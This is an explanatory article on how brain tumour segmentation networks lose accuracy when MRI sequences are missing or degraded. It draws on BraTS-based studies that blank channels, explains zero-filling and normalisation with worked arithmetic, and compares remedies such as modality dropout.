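# How medical image segmentation models fail when input channels are missing, and how clinicians can detect it

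## What are input channels, and why do some go missing?

Medical image segmentation marks which parts of a scan belong to a structure such as an organ or a tumour. An MRI scan of the head is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, called voxels, each with one brightness value. A segmentation labels every voxel as tumour or not, or as one of several kinds of tumour tissue. The labelled voxels form an outline with a shape and a volume. Neural networks now draw these outlines automatically, many of them using several images of the same patient at once. If one of those images is missing or spoiled, the network may still return an outline that looks reasonable but is badly wrong. This is a silent failure if it comes without an error message or warning.

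Much of the research concerns gliomas, the most common tumours that start in the brain, and especially glioblastoma, the most aggressive type. *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2021) lists the main uses of a tumour outline as planning surgery, guiding instruments during a procedure, tracking growth and preparing radiotherapy maps. In radiotherapy, the outline directly affects where the dose goes. *GlioMODA* (Canisius, Buchner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the solid core of the tumour helps to define the gross tumour volume, while the swelling around it (oedema) helps to define the clinical target volume, a wider zone that includes tissue the tumour has infiltrated. Tracing these regions by hand is slow, and two experts will draw somewhat different outlines.

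### Four images in one stack

An MRI scanner can produce several kinds of image of the same head, depending on its settings. Each kind is called a sequence, and brain tumour work relies on four.

T1 shows the general anatomy, with fluid dark. T1ce is the same kind of image taken after an injection of a gadolinium contrast agent. Healthy brain vessels keep the agent out of the surrounding tissue, but the leaky vessels of an aggressive tumour let it through, so those areas appear bright. Radiologists compare T1ce with plain T1 because blood from a haemorrhage can be bright on both. Water is bright on T2, so both oedema and the normal fluid in and around the brain stand out. FLAIR is a T2-weighted image that suppresses the signal from free fluid, which makes oedema beside a fluid-filled cavity easier to see. T2 and FLAIR therefore show much of the same information.

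Before a network can use the four images together, software has to line them up, because patients move between sequences and the slices differ in thickness and angle. *Robust Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Glioblastoma on Routine Clinical MRI Scans* (Eijgelaar, Visser and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical procedure. Software rotated and shifted T1, T2 and FLAIR to match T1ce, aligned the set to a standard brain template, and resampled everything to 1 mm cubes. It also corrected gradual drifts in brightness and removed the skull from the images. Afterwards, a given grid position refers to the same bit of tissue in every image, and each voxel has four numbers. Each image is a channel, in the same sense as the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph.

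The network has a fixed number of slots for channels, in a fixed order. *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses nnU-Net, a popular segmentation program that configures itself to each new dataset, and numbers the slots 0000 to 0003 for T1ce, T1, FLAIR and T2. The scanner's description of each image is usually lost before this stage, because conversion to the research file format NIfTI strips the metadata, as Baid and colleagues note. The network therefore treats a T2 image in the FLAIR slot as FLAIR. If an image is missing, its slot must still be filled before the network can run, commonly with an array of zeros (zero-filling). In Eijgelaar and colleagues' set-up, zero was the average brightness of the available data, so the network received a uniform grey block.

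### Tumour regions and how to score an outline

Experts who label these scans distinguish three tissues: enhancing tumour, which is brighter on T1ce than on T1; the dead or non-enhancing part of the core, typically dark on T1ce; and oedema mixed with invading tumour, bright on FLAIR. Researchers usually score three nested regions built from them:

- Enhancing tumour: the enhancing tissue alone.
- Tumour core: enhancing tissue plus the dead or non-enhancing part.
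- Whole tumour: the core plus the oedema.

The outer edge of the whole tumour is the edge of the oedema, so most of the information about where it lies comes from FLAIR and T2. Identifying the enhancing tumour depends on T1ce. Definitions vary slightly between studies. Eijgelaar and colleagues, for instance, outlined the enhancing tissue and the dead tissue it encloses, but left out solid tumour that does not enhance.

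The standard score is Dice, which measures overlap between the predicted outline and the expert's reference outline:

Dice = 2 × (volume in both outlines) ÷ (predicted volume + reference volume)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If the reference tumour measures 40 mL and a network marks 24 mL, all of it inside the true tumour, Dice is 2 × 24 ÷ (24 + 40) = 0.75. If another network marks 40 mL, of which 30 mL is correct, Dice is 2 × 30 ÷ (40 + 40) = 0.75. The two networks get the same score, although the first missed 40% of the tumour and the second missed 25% and marked 10 mL of healthy brain as tumour.

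HD95 instead measures the distance between the borders of two outlines. It is the 95th percentile, in millimetres, of the distances from each point on either border to the nearest point on the other. The older Hausdorff distance uses the maximum, so a single stray voxel can determine the result. A few stray voxels have little effect on HD95, but it still rises sharply when a network falsely marks a sizeable region far from the tumour, an error that may barely change Dice.

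### The BraTS benchmark

Most of the networks in this field were trained on data from the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), which has run every year since 2012. The organisers release scans with expert outlines for training, then rank the teams' networks on a hidden set of patients. The 2021 edition drew on 2,040 patients from many institutions. Scanners and image quality varied, but every patient had all four sequences, and Baid and colleagues had already aligned the scans to a template, resampled them to 1 mm and removed the skull.

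That has not changed as the benchmark has grown. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) describes a collection of 2,877 glioma cases, before and after treatment, each with four aligned sequences. The 2026 data on brain metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body) contain 1,296 training and 179 validation cases, all complete according to Liu and Wang.

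BraTS and similar datasets are complete because their curators select patients who have all four sequences. Part of the BraTS material comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. *Advancing The Cancer Genome Atlas glioma MRI collections with expert segmentation labels* reports that its curators took 135 of 262 glioblastoma patients and 108 of 199 with lower-grade glioma, because they required a scan from before surgery with all four sequences. *A large open access dataset of brain metastasis 3D segmentations on MRI* presents a public collection from Yale that included only patients with four sequences and no significant motion. The BraTS organisers recognise the gap, and *BraTS orchestrator* (2025) lists a separate task in which algorithms synthesise a missing sequence. But a standard model, meaning a network trained on the segmentation data in the ordinary way, gets no training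 examples with a missing sequence.

### Four problems under one name

In the simplest case, a channel is missing because nobody acquired the image. The model then receives zeros or some other filler in its place.

An image can also be present but unusable, because the patient moved or because the scan stopped short of the top of the head. *Beyond hand-crafted features for pretherapeutic molecular status identification of pediatric low-grade gliomas* reports that, of 397 children at a Toronto hospital, 45 had no FLAIR image and another 16 had one degraded by motion. In *The added value of MRI radiomics and deep learning for glioblastoma prognostication*, Abler, Pusterla and colleagues (2025) selected patients with all four sequences from five Swiss centres and the University of Pennsylvania, then inspected the scans by eye. They still removed about 4.6% of the data, all of which a program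 that only counted files would have accepted. Poor image quality affected 2.9%, incomplete coverage of the brain 1.5%, and poor alignment between sequences 0.3%, with some scans having more than one of these problems.

Software can also fail to find an image that is present and usable. Hospital archives store each image with text fields describing it, and the wording differs between sites and scanners. Abler and colleagues identified their sequences with semi-automatic rules tailored to each dataset. Rules written for one hospital can miss a FLAIR image that another hospital files under a different name, or mislabel an image.

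The fourth problem is a slot with the wrong image in it, which can result from a wrong label. Sometimes the substitution is deliberate. Liu and Wang's software copies FLAIR into the T2 slot when a patient has no T2, because they considered FLAIR the closest contrast. They never used this fallback, since all their cases were complete. Deliberate and accidental substitutions both leave no slot empty, so a check for blank channels won't detect them.

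The distinction between missing and degraded channels matters because the usual experiment takes a patient's complete set of images and blanks one channel. Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Robust Glioblastoma Segmentation and Volumetry Without T2-FLAIR* and acknowledge that it does not capture motion, partial coverage, misalignment or unusual brightness. Results from blanked channels apply to absent images but may not carry over to degraded ones, such as a blurred FLAIR.

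### Why it happens

Some patients have no T1ce scan because kidney disease or an earlier allergic reaction prevents them from having the contrast agent. *AMGFormer* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 5 to 10%, a figure taken from a 2017 manual on contrast media rather than from its own count of patients.

Hospitals also skip sequences to save time. The full standard protocol takes about 21 minutes, according to Canisius and colleagues, and a shorter one costs less, is easier on the patient and leaves less opportunity to move. Emergency departments have further reasons to scan quickly. For the scans surgeons use for navigation, a single T1ce of about 3 minutes can be enough, compared with about 9.5 minutes for all four sequences at one London centre, according to *Brain tumour segmentation with incomplete imaging data* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2023). Equipment and habits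 also differ between hospitals, and old archives reflect whatever was routine at the time. In the TCGA glioblastoma collection, 114 of 262 patients had no FLAIR, according to *Comparison of MRI radiomics-based machine learning survival models in predicting prognosis*.

Patients also move during scans, which causes artefacts. Ruffle and colleagues cite motion artefacts in 7.5% of outpatient and 29.4% of inpatient MRI studies, although the inpatient figure also includes emergency patients, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Your Donations in Action*. Both figures come from Jalal Andre and colleagues at the University of Washington, who reviewed one randomly chosen week of scans from three scanners in April 2014, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Patient Movement During MRI Expensive for Radiology* (2015) reports. Of the 1,238 sequences in 192 examinations, 203 had moderate or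 severe artefacts, according to Radiology Business' *Patient motion during MRI is $115,000 problem*. The sample included other body parts, but brain scans made up 56.7% of the examinations with moderate or severe motion.

One week is a small sample, and other counts differ widely. *Quantifying the Financial Savings of Motion Correction* (2020) found motion corruption in only 2.0% of the brain MRI sequences reviewed, compared with the 16% with moderate or severe artefacts in Seattle. Differences in the patients and in the threshold for calling an image corrupted probably explain much of the gap. Andre's group later reviewed scanner logs for 142,668 sequences and found that staff had repeated 12.3% and cut short 4.5%, for motion among other reasons. A repeat can give the radiologist a usable image, but it may leave two versions of the same sequence on file, either of which the software could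 use. Staff do not repeat every blurred image. Andre told AuntMinnie that radiologists tend to interpret images despite motion that is not too severe, so flawed images stay in the record and reach the segmentation program like any others.

### How often channels are missing

Eijgelaar and colleagues provide the most useful count for brain tumours. They included all 634 patients who had surgery for glioblastoma at six hospitals in 2012 and 2013 and had a contrast-enhanced T1 scan (T1ce). Of these, 345 (54%) lacked at least one of the other sequences (T1, T2 or FLAIR). Including patients without a T1ce could only have raised that figure. A network trained only on BraTS did far worse on patients with missing sequences than on those with complete scans.

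Those scans are now more than a decade old. *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* (Pemberton, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used the same hospital collection, so its count does not provide independent confirmation, but it does break the count down by sequence. Two newer sources come from Asia. *GMENet* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needed only T1ce and FLAIR, but most patients at the study's main hospital lacked one or the other. *ViBMR* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted all four sequences across general brain MRI.

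| Patients | Number | Missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, six hospitals (Eijgelaar and colleagues) | 634 | T1, T2 or FLAIR | 54% |
| Glioma, 12 hospitals (Pemberton and colleagues) | 480 | T1 | 43% |
| | | T2 | 39% |
| | | FLAIR | 4% |
| Glioma, one Shanghai hospital (Song and colleagues) | 693 | T1ce or FLAIR | 64% |
| Any brain MRI, one Vietnamese hospital (Le and colleagues) | 3,649 | Any of the four | 74% |

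The Vietnamese figure gives a fair idea of the inputs a segmentation program would receive if a hospital ran it on every brain scan, but it would mislead as an estimate for tumour patients. Of the 3,649 studies, 2,411 had T1, T2 and FLAIR but no contrast image, and the most common abnormality was disease of the brain's small vessels, which doctors can often assess without contrast.

The gaps also vary by tumour type. In the breakdown by Pemberton and colleagues, one hospital had 104 patients with low-grade glioma, of whom 99 had no T1 and 99 had no T2. Among the same hospital's 54 glioblastoma patients, only two lacked a T1 and two lacked a T2. A second hospital had almost the same split. Either the scanning protocol or the way staff gathered the images for research could have produced this pattern. In both cases, an average such as 54% predicts little about a particular clinic, where nearly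 every patient with one kind of tumour may lack a sequence that hardly any patients with another kind lack.

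## How far does accuracy fall, and which missing images do the most harm?

Most measurements come from brain glioma experiments that blank one channel in scans from patients who have all four channels. The loss of accuracy ranges from none to near-total failure, and it often affects only one tumour region.

### Without FLAIR, most of the oedema disappears

Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) at LMU University Hospital in Munich ran the most thorough test of a missing FLAIR image, reported in *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR*. They trained nnU-Net on 848 patients from BraTS 2021 and tested it on 403 glioblastoma patients from the University of Pennsylvania. BraTS 2021 normally includes the Pennsylvania patients, so the team removed these patients before training and did not use them to choose settings.

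Every test patient had all four sequences. The team ran the network on all four, then replaced the FLAIR channel with zeros and ran it again. The anatomy, the other three images and the expert's outline stayed the same, so any change in the score comes from replacing the FLAIR channel.

When zeros replaced the FLAIR images, the median Dice for the whole tumour fell from 0.955 to 0.604, and a quarter of the patients scored below 0.46. Median HD95 rose from 1.73 to 17.24 mm. Median Dice for the other two regions changed little, falling from 0.941 to 0.924 for the enhancing tumour and from 0.965 to 0.944 for the tumour core. When Dice was averaged across the three regions for each patient, the median was still 0.810, compared with 0.950 on complete scans. That average alone would make a severe failure in one region look like a moderate loss of quality.

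The outlines were mostly too small. If every voxel the network marked was tumour, a Dice of 0.604 means it found about 43% of the tumour's volume. On average, the predicted whole tumour was 45.6 mL smaller than the one the expert outlined. The error varied too much between patients to be corrected by adding a fixed 46 mL to every result. Its 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of individual errors, ran from −108 to +17 mL.

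Nearly all of the lost volume was oedema. The preprint of this work by Öchsner and colleagues also reports a version of the network that labels each tissue separately instead of the three nested regions. Its median Dice for oedema fell from 0.92 to 0.14, and a quarter of the patients had scores of 0.03 or less. The network still scored 0.91 on enhancing tissue and 0.89 on the dead or non-enhancing core. Since the whole tumour includes the core, the whole-tumour score of 0.604 probably means that the network still outlined the core well but missed most of the oedema around it.

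### The other three images held most of the information

A drop this large could mean that only FLAIR shows the oedema clearly enough to outline. To check this, Öchsner and colleagues tested three other models on the same patients without FLAIR.

The first was a dedicated model, the same nnU-Net trained from the start on T1, T1ce and T2 only. The second used modality dropout, which blanks channels at random during training. Here it blanked only FLAIR, in 35% of the training samples. The third was TumorSynth, an existing program designed to segment brain scans of any contrast and resolution.

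| Model and input | Whole tumour (Dice) | Tumour core (Dice) | Enhancing tumour (Dice) | Whole tumour (HD95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, all four images | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.941 | 1.73 mm |
| Standard model, FLAIR zeroed | 0.604 | 0.944 | 0.924 | 17.24 mm |
| Dropout-trained model, FLAIR zeroed | 0.926 | 0.962 | 0.935 | 2.45 mm |
| Dedicated model, no FLAIR channel | 0.935 | 0.963 | 0.936 | 2.24 mm |
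| TumorSynth, no FLAIR | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.693 | 5.00 mm |

The dedicated model scored 0.935 on the whole tumour using the same three images as the failing standard model. The loss of information unique to FLAIR therefore explains only about 0.02 of the standard model's 0.35 drop. The rest comes from what the standard model learned during training.

The systematic shortfall in the volume estimates also disappeared. The mean error was 0.8 mL for both the dropout-trained and the dedicated model, with limits of agreement of about −21 to +22 mL for the dropout-trained model and −23 to +25 mL for the dedicated one. Estimates for individual patients could still be off by 20 mL.

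Dropout training barely reduced accuracy when FLAIR was present. The median differences in Dice from the standard model were below 0.001 in every region, well within the 0.015 that the team had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Blanking FLAIR in half of the training samples instead of 35% gave nearly the same results. The dedicated model can't use FLAIR even when it is available, and on complete scans its Dice was lower than the dropout-trained model's by a median of 0.017 on the whole tumour and 0.029 on oedema.

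TumorSynth was less accurate than the standard model on complete scans, scoring 0.902 on the whole tumour, but it lost less than 0.02 without FLAIR. Öchsner and colleagues caution against treating this as a fair comparison, because TumorSynth's developers intended it for much broader use. With FLAIR present, its mean volume error was only 0.04 mL, even though its outlines were clearly worse than nnU-Net's, because the healthy tissue it marked by mistake offset the tumour it missed. A mean volume error close to zero is therefore weak evidence that the outlines are right.

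The Munich results come from clean, consistent data. The Pennsylvania scans were prepared in the same way as the training scans, had similar acquisition settings, and all showed untreated tumours. Each patient also had a FLAIR image, which the team removed, whereas a patient who never had one may have had a different scanner or a hurried examination.

### Patients whose images really were missing

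Eijgelaar and colleagues had tested such patients six years earlier. They trained DeepMedic, which was among the best performers in the 2016 BraTS challenge but is old by current standards, on only 93 BraTS patients. Their target region was similar to the tumour core, so the score did not include oedema.

The network reached a median Dice of 0.81 on held-out BraTS patients, but 0.49 on 168 test patients from six hospitals. Among the hospital patients, the median was 0.65 for those with all four sequences and 0.095 for those missing at least one. In one patient with neither T2 nor FLAIR, the network's outline scored 0.001, meaning practically no overlap with the tumour.

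The missing images can't explain the whole gap between 0.65 and 0.095, because they were concentrated in particular hospitals. One hospital lacked T2 and another lacked both T2 and FLAIR for a large share of its patients. The second had a median Dice of 0.01, while four of the others had medians around 0.55. Hospitals also differ in scanners, settings and slice thickness, which ranged from 0.5 to 6 mm in this collection. These differences matter, since Dice was 0.16 lower for patients with complete scans than for the BraTS patients.

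To separate the two effects, the team took complete scans from 20 patients at a single hospital and blanked T1, T2 and FLAIR in every combination, always keeping T1ce. Every comparison therefore used the same patients, scanners and reference outlines.

| Images blanked | Median Dice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| T1 | 0.66 |
| T2 | 0.30 |
| FLAIR | 0.13 |
| T1 and FLAIR | 0.41 |
| T2 and FLAIR | 0.03 |
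| T1, T2 and FLAIR | 0.16 |

Blanking FLAIR alone lowered accuracy by 0.40, so missing images can cause a severe drop even without differences between hospitals. We can't tell from this exactly how much of the original gap missing images explain, but Eijgelaar and colleagues attribute the largest performance differences to them.

Blanking T1 raised the network's score when it should have lowered it. The score rose from 0.53 to 0.66 when T1 was the only missing image, from 0.13 to 0.41 when FLAIR was already missing, and from 0.03 to 0.16 when T2 and FLAIR were both already missing. Twenty patients is a small group, but the team observed the same trend at the other hospitals. Nobody can therefore predict the effect of losing two images by adding up the effects of losing each one.

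Eijgelaar and colleagues then retrained the network with what they called sparsified training, an early use of modality dropout. They blanked T1, T2 and FLAIR independently, each with a probability of 20%, so about half of the training examples stayed complete. The retrained network did better on every combination of missing images, with the largest gain when FLAIR was missing. After a strict correction for 72 comparisons, the gains were statistically significant when the missing images were FLAIR alone, T1 alone, FLAIR and T1, or FLAIR and T2. The median on complete scans also rose, from 0.53 to 0.77, but that gain was not statistically significant.

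Adding real hospital scans to the training data, including incomplete ones, helped more than sparsified training. For the patient who had scored 0.001, sparsified training raised the Dice to 0.41, while a network that had also trained on scans from five of the six hospitals reached 0.82. The models with the most training data had medians of about 0.85 on both complete and incomplete scans. Sparsified training made no difference to them, presumably because their training data already included many incomplete scans. Networks whose added hospital scans were all complete still lost accuracy when an image was missing.

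These results disagree with the Munich study about how much FLAIR matters for the tumour core. Blanking FLAIR cut DeepMedic's score from 0.53 to 0.13 on a target close to the core, but lowered the core score of Munich's nnU-Net by only 0.02. nnU-Net was trained on about nine times as many patients and tested on scans much like its training scans, whereas DeepMedic already performed poorly on the hospital scans before any channel was blanked. Either difference could explain the disagreement, as could the design of the networks. The comparison does show that FLAIR can matter for more than oedema.

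### Without T1ce, the enhancing tumour goes

Neither study removed T1ce. Kumar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation*, did, using three standard models trained on 800 BraTS 2021 patients. One was nnU-Net. The other two, SwinUNETR and VT-UNet, use transformers, a type of network that compares distant parts of an image directly. Kumar and Aggarwal filled one channel at a time with zeros and recorded how much Dice each region lost. They tabulate the losses for the image that radiologists consider most important to each region:

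| Network | Whole tumour without FLAIR | Tumour core without T1ce | Enhancing tumour without T1ce |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.80 |
| SwinUNETR | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| VT-UNet | −0.25 | −0.62 | −0.84 |

The three networks had scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on the enhancing tumour with complete validation scans, so they lost almost all of their accuracy on it when T1ce was removed. This differs from the failure in Munich, where the remaining images held most of the information the network needed. Without T1ce, most of the evidence for enhancement is absent, and no training method is likely to recover all of it.

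Without FLAIR, nnU-Net lost 0.31 in accuracy, while SwinUNETR, trained on the same patients, lost only 0.10. The size of the failure on one network is therefore a poor guide to its size on another. The nnU-Net figure is close to the 0.35 measured in Munich, which is reassuring because the two groups trained and tested separately.

A model can also score better on complete scans but lose more accuracy when an image is missing. Kumar and Aggarwal rebuilt each network with Hyper-Connections, an adaptive way of mixing information between layers. In VT-UNet, this raised the whole-tumour Dice on complete validation scans by about 0.005, but the drop in Dice without FLAIR grew from 0.25 to between 0.31 and 0.35, depending on the version. They consider the stronger dependence on FLAIR progress, since radiologists also use FLAIR to judge the extent of a tumour. It is a drawback for a hospital that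 sometimes has no FLAIR image, and a score on complete scans would not reveal it.

### A conflicting result: BMDS-Net

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BMDS-Net*, report a very different ranking. They also took a Swin UNETR trained on complete BraTS 2021 scans and filled one channel at a time with zeros, but they give only the mean Dice over the three regions. It was 0.901 with all four images, 0.877 without FLAIR, 0.848 without T1ce, 0.768 without T1 and 0.364 without T2. Their own network, BMDS-Net, is a modified Swin UNETR meant to cope better with missing images. The ranking was the same for BMDS-Net, and its mean Dice was at most 0.024 higher than the original's, reaching 0.388 without T2.

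The mean score of 0.364 without T2 is too low to be explained by the loss of essential information about oedema alone, which is the explanation Zhou and colleagues give. On complete scans, the original network scored 0.928 on the whole tumour, 0.911 on the core and 0.863 on the enhancing tumour. If removing T2 had reduced the whole-tumour score to zero and left the other two unchanged, the mean would still have been 0.59. The network must therefore also have lost much of the core or the enhancing tumour, and neither depends on seeing oedema.

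The result without T1ce is just as hard to accept. For the mean Dice to stay at 0.848, the enhancing tumour must have kept a Dice of about 0.70 or more, unless losing T1ce somehow improved the other two regions. Kumar and Aggarwal tested the same type of network on the same dataset, also replacing missing images with zeros, and its Dice on the enhancing tumour fell by 0.88. By their figures, the mean without T1ce would be at most about 0.44.

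A mix-up of labels would explain both problems. Zhou and colleagues describe their input channels in the order FLAIR, T1, T1ce, T2, but their table of results runs T1, T1ce, T2, FLAIR. If the test blanked the channels in the first order and the table named them in the second, every result would have the wrong name:

| Mean Dice | Missing image as published | Missing image if the labels slipped |
|---|---|---|
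| 0.768 | T1 | FLAIR |
| 0.848 | T1ce | T1 |
| 0.364 | T2 | T1ce |
| 0.877 | FLAIR | T2 |

With the labels shifted, losing T1ce does the most harm, losing FLAIR comes second, and losing T1 or T2 matters much less. The mean without T1ce would be 0.364, which fits under the ceiling of 0.44. The labeling error is inferred from the numbers, and the paper does not acknowledge or correct one. Networks can also learn unusual dependencies in training, so the model may really depend on T2. The code is public, and rerunning the test with one known channel blanked could settle the question. Until someone does that, the BMDS-Net result is a poor reason to rank T2 first.

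### Which image matters for which region

For the enhancing tumour, losing T1ce does the most harm, and the evidence for this is about as consistent as any in this field. All three of Kumar and Aggarwal's networks failed almost completely without it, while removing FLAIR in the Munich study changed little. *D3Seg* (2026) compared several networks designed to handle missing images, and removing T1ce still noticeably reduced accuracy on both the enhancing tumour and the core.

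T1ce also matters most for the tumour core, at least in recent networks trained on BraTS 2021, which lost between 0.43 and 0.62 without it. A network can do well on the core with T1ce alone if it has trained that way. *Brain tumor segmentation using deep learning* used a separate model for each set of images, and T1ce alone matched T1ce plus FLAIR on the core. That pair did at least as well as all four images on both the core and the enhancing tumour. A standard model, however, can fail on the core even when T1ce is present. DeepMedic scored 0.16 with T1ce alone because it had never trained on such input.

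Losing FLAIR reduces whole-tumour accuracy more than losing any other image, by 0.10 to 0.35 in standard models. Networks built for missing images also lose accuracy. One of the newest, in *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities* (2026), fell from 0.955 to 0.766 without FLAIR. In *D3Seg*, however, losing FLAIR affected the whole tumour less than losing T1ce affected the other two regions.

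Plain T1 probably matters least. DeepMedic improved without it, and the only sign of serious harm is the 0.768 in the BMDS-Net table, which may be for FLAIR instead.

The effect of losing T2 is less clear. Because T2 overlaps with FLAIR, a network that has both may lose little without T2, while a network that has already lost FLAIR may depend on T2 heavily. DeepMedic's results partly fit this, with scores of 0.30 without T2 and 0.03 without both T2 and FLAIR. But those results come from an old network and 20 patients, and the only other figure for a standard model without T2 is the disputed one from BMDS-Net. Kumar and Aggarwal also removed T2 but show the results only as charts. The glioma patients that Pemberton and colleagues described lacked T2 far more often than FLAIR, so clinics with similar patients would encounter missing T2 more often, even though the effect of missing FLAIR has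 been measured better.

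## Why does the network fail when the remaining images still show the tumour?

The dedicated model that Öchsner and colleagues trained without FLAIR still outlined the whole tumour well, so T1, T1ce and T2 must show most of it. Their standard model received the same three images, with zeros in the FLAIR slot, and missed most of the oedema. The reason lies in what the standard model does with those zeros.

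### What zero means after normalisation

MRI brightness has no fixed unit. The same tissue might measure 300 on one scanner and 900 on another, so software rescales each image before the network receives it. The usual method subtracts the image's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the brightness varies:

normalised value = (brightness − mean) ÷ standard deviation

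Suppose a FLAIR image has a mean brightness of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After normalisation, a voxel of oedema with a brightness of 500 has the value 2.0, and a voxel of average brightness has the value 0. Most of the brain is healthy even in a patient with a large tumour, so values near 0 usually belong to healthy tissue.

The Munich team inserted its zeros after this step, which gave every voxel the FLAIR value of average tissue. Because nothing in the input marks the channel as missing, the network processes the zeros as it would a real FLAIR image with no bright patches. On FLAIR, the absence of bright patches means there is no oedema.

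The network's first layer consists of filters. Each filter multiplies the values in a small neighbourhood by weights that it learned in training, adds up the results across all the channels, and passes on a strong signal if the total is high enough. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers, reduced to one voxel and two channels. The filter detects oedema when this total exceeds 1:

0.3 × T2 + 0.9 × FLAIR

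In a voxel of oedema with T2 = 1.5 and FLAIR = 2.0, the total is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.25, and the filter detects the oedema. With FLAIR set to zero, the total falls to 0.45 and the filter misses the oedema, even though it is still bright on the T2 image. A filter that relied on T2, with a weight of 0.9, would reach 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from T2 alone and detect it.

That T2 filter would also pick up the normal fluid in the brain, which is bright on T2 too. Without FLAIR, a network has to separate oedema from fluid in some other way, for example with T1, where fluid is dark. Suppose T1 is −0.3 in oedema and −2.0 in fluid, and T2 is 2.5 in fluid. The filter 0.9 × T2 + 0.9 × T1 then gives 1.08 for oedema and 0.45 for fluid, which are on the correct sides of the threshold. A dedicated model can learn combinations like this. Training gives a standard model little pressure to do so, since FLAIR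 separates oedema from fluid more easily and was present in every training case.

A real network has many filters in many layers, and nnU-Net also rescales each filter's output before applying the threshold. In this simple example, rescaling could raise the weak T2 signal back above the threshold, but it would also raise the signal from normal fluid. The arithmetic illustrates the kind of error involved, but the Munich study did not trace that error through the actual network.

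The study's results fit this account. The network's outlines were usually too small, as we would expect if the network treats zeros in the FLAIR slot as a sign of healthy tissue. If the zeros had only caused random errors, it might have marked too much tissue about as often as too little.

### Other ways to fill the slot

A missing channel can also be filled with values other than zero. The table shows the same illustrative filter applied to four versions of the FLAIR channel, with normal fluid at T2 = 2.5 and FLAIR = −1.5. A total above 1 counts as oedema.

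| What is in the FLAIR slot | Total for oedema | Total for normal fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Real FLAIR | 2.25 | −0.60 |
| Zero after normalisation | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Copy of T2 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| Zero before normalisation, rescaled with a fixed mean of 300 and standard deviation of 100 | −2.25 | −1.95 |

Filling the slot with the image's mean brightness is the same as filling it with zeros after normalisation. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) notes that, in ordinary tabular data, mean filling understates how much a variable varies and breaks the relationships between variables. In a brain scan, it breaks the relationship between T2 and FLAIR, which are both bright in oedema but differ in fluid. In the table, fluid scores higher than oedema when the FLAIR slot is filled with zeros, so lowering the threshold would add false detections before it recovered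 any oedema.

Copying T2 into the empty FLAIR slot lets the filter detect the oedema it missed, but also makes it mark normal fluid as oedema. When T2 is missing, Liu and Wang's software copies FLAIR into the T2 slot instead. This works better here, giving totals of 2.40 for oedema and −1.80 for fluid. However, other filters may need fluid to be bright on T2.

The effect of inserting zeros before normalisation depends on the software. If the software rescales each image by its own mean and standard deviation, an empty image makes it divide zero by zero, because the image's standard deviation is zero. Some programs guard against this and leave the zeros as they are, while others produce invalid numbers. If the software uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for every patient, the empty channel becomes extremely dark, which in the table counts even more strongly against oedema. Eijgelaar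 and colleagues avoided these problems by adjusting their normalisation to leave empty channels unchanged. Two hospitals that both fill missing channels with zeros could therefore still give the network different inputs.

Zeros can also do harm by shrinking the totals inside the network. *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) found that a network's output varies with the number of missing inputs, whatever the remaining inputs contain. The paper's remedy, Sparsity Normalization, scales up the remaining inputs. If one of four channels is missing, it multiplies each of the others by 4/3. In the illustrative filter, this raises the total for oedema from 0.45 to 0.60, which is still too low because FLAIR supplied much more than a quarter of the original total.

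A missing scan can also be filled with random noise. *Automatic Segmentation of Medial Temporal Lobe Subregions* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to segment the brain's memory regions from several MRI scans, randomly replacing some of them with noise to force the network to extract useful features from all of them. This network handled poor images better than one that used a single scan. But the two networks differed in the number of scans as well as in their training, so the comparison doesn't show whether noise is a better filler than zeros.

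A network can also do without a filler. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient-Guided Modality Decoupling for Missing-Modality Robustness* that zeros mislead the network. In their design, each channel has its own small input network, and a later step combines the results from whichever channels are present. If FLAIR is missing, its input network is switched off. This requires a different network from the standard one, which expects all four channels to be filled.

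### Splitting the drop into lost information and mismatch

The drop in accuracy has two parts: the information lost with the channel, and the mismatch between the zero-filled input and anything the network met in training. The dedicated model's score separates them:

- Lost information = complete score − dedicated model's score
- Mismatch with training = dedicated model's score − zero-filled score

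The median Dice scores from the Munich study give the following split when FLAIR is missing.

| Region | Complete | Dedicated | Zero-filled | Lost information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.604 | 0.020 | 0.331 |
| Tumour core | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

For the whole tumour, mismatch accounts for about 94% of the drop. These figures are approximate, because the difference between two medians is generally not the same as the median of the paired differences. Without FLAIR, the whole-tumour medians of the dropout-trained and standard models differ by 0.322, whereas the median difference within patients was 0.311, which suggests an error of about 0.01. That is large relative to the 0.02 drop attributed to lost information, but small relative to the 0.33 attributed to mismatch.

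The split also depends on the network, since a better dedicated model might extract more from the same three images, which would make the share of lost information even smaller.

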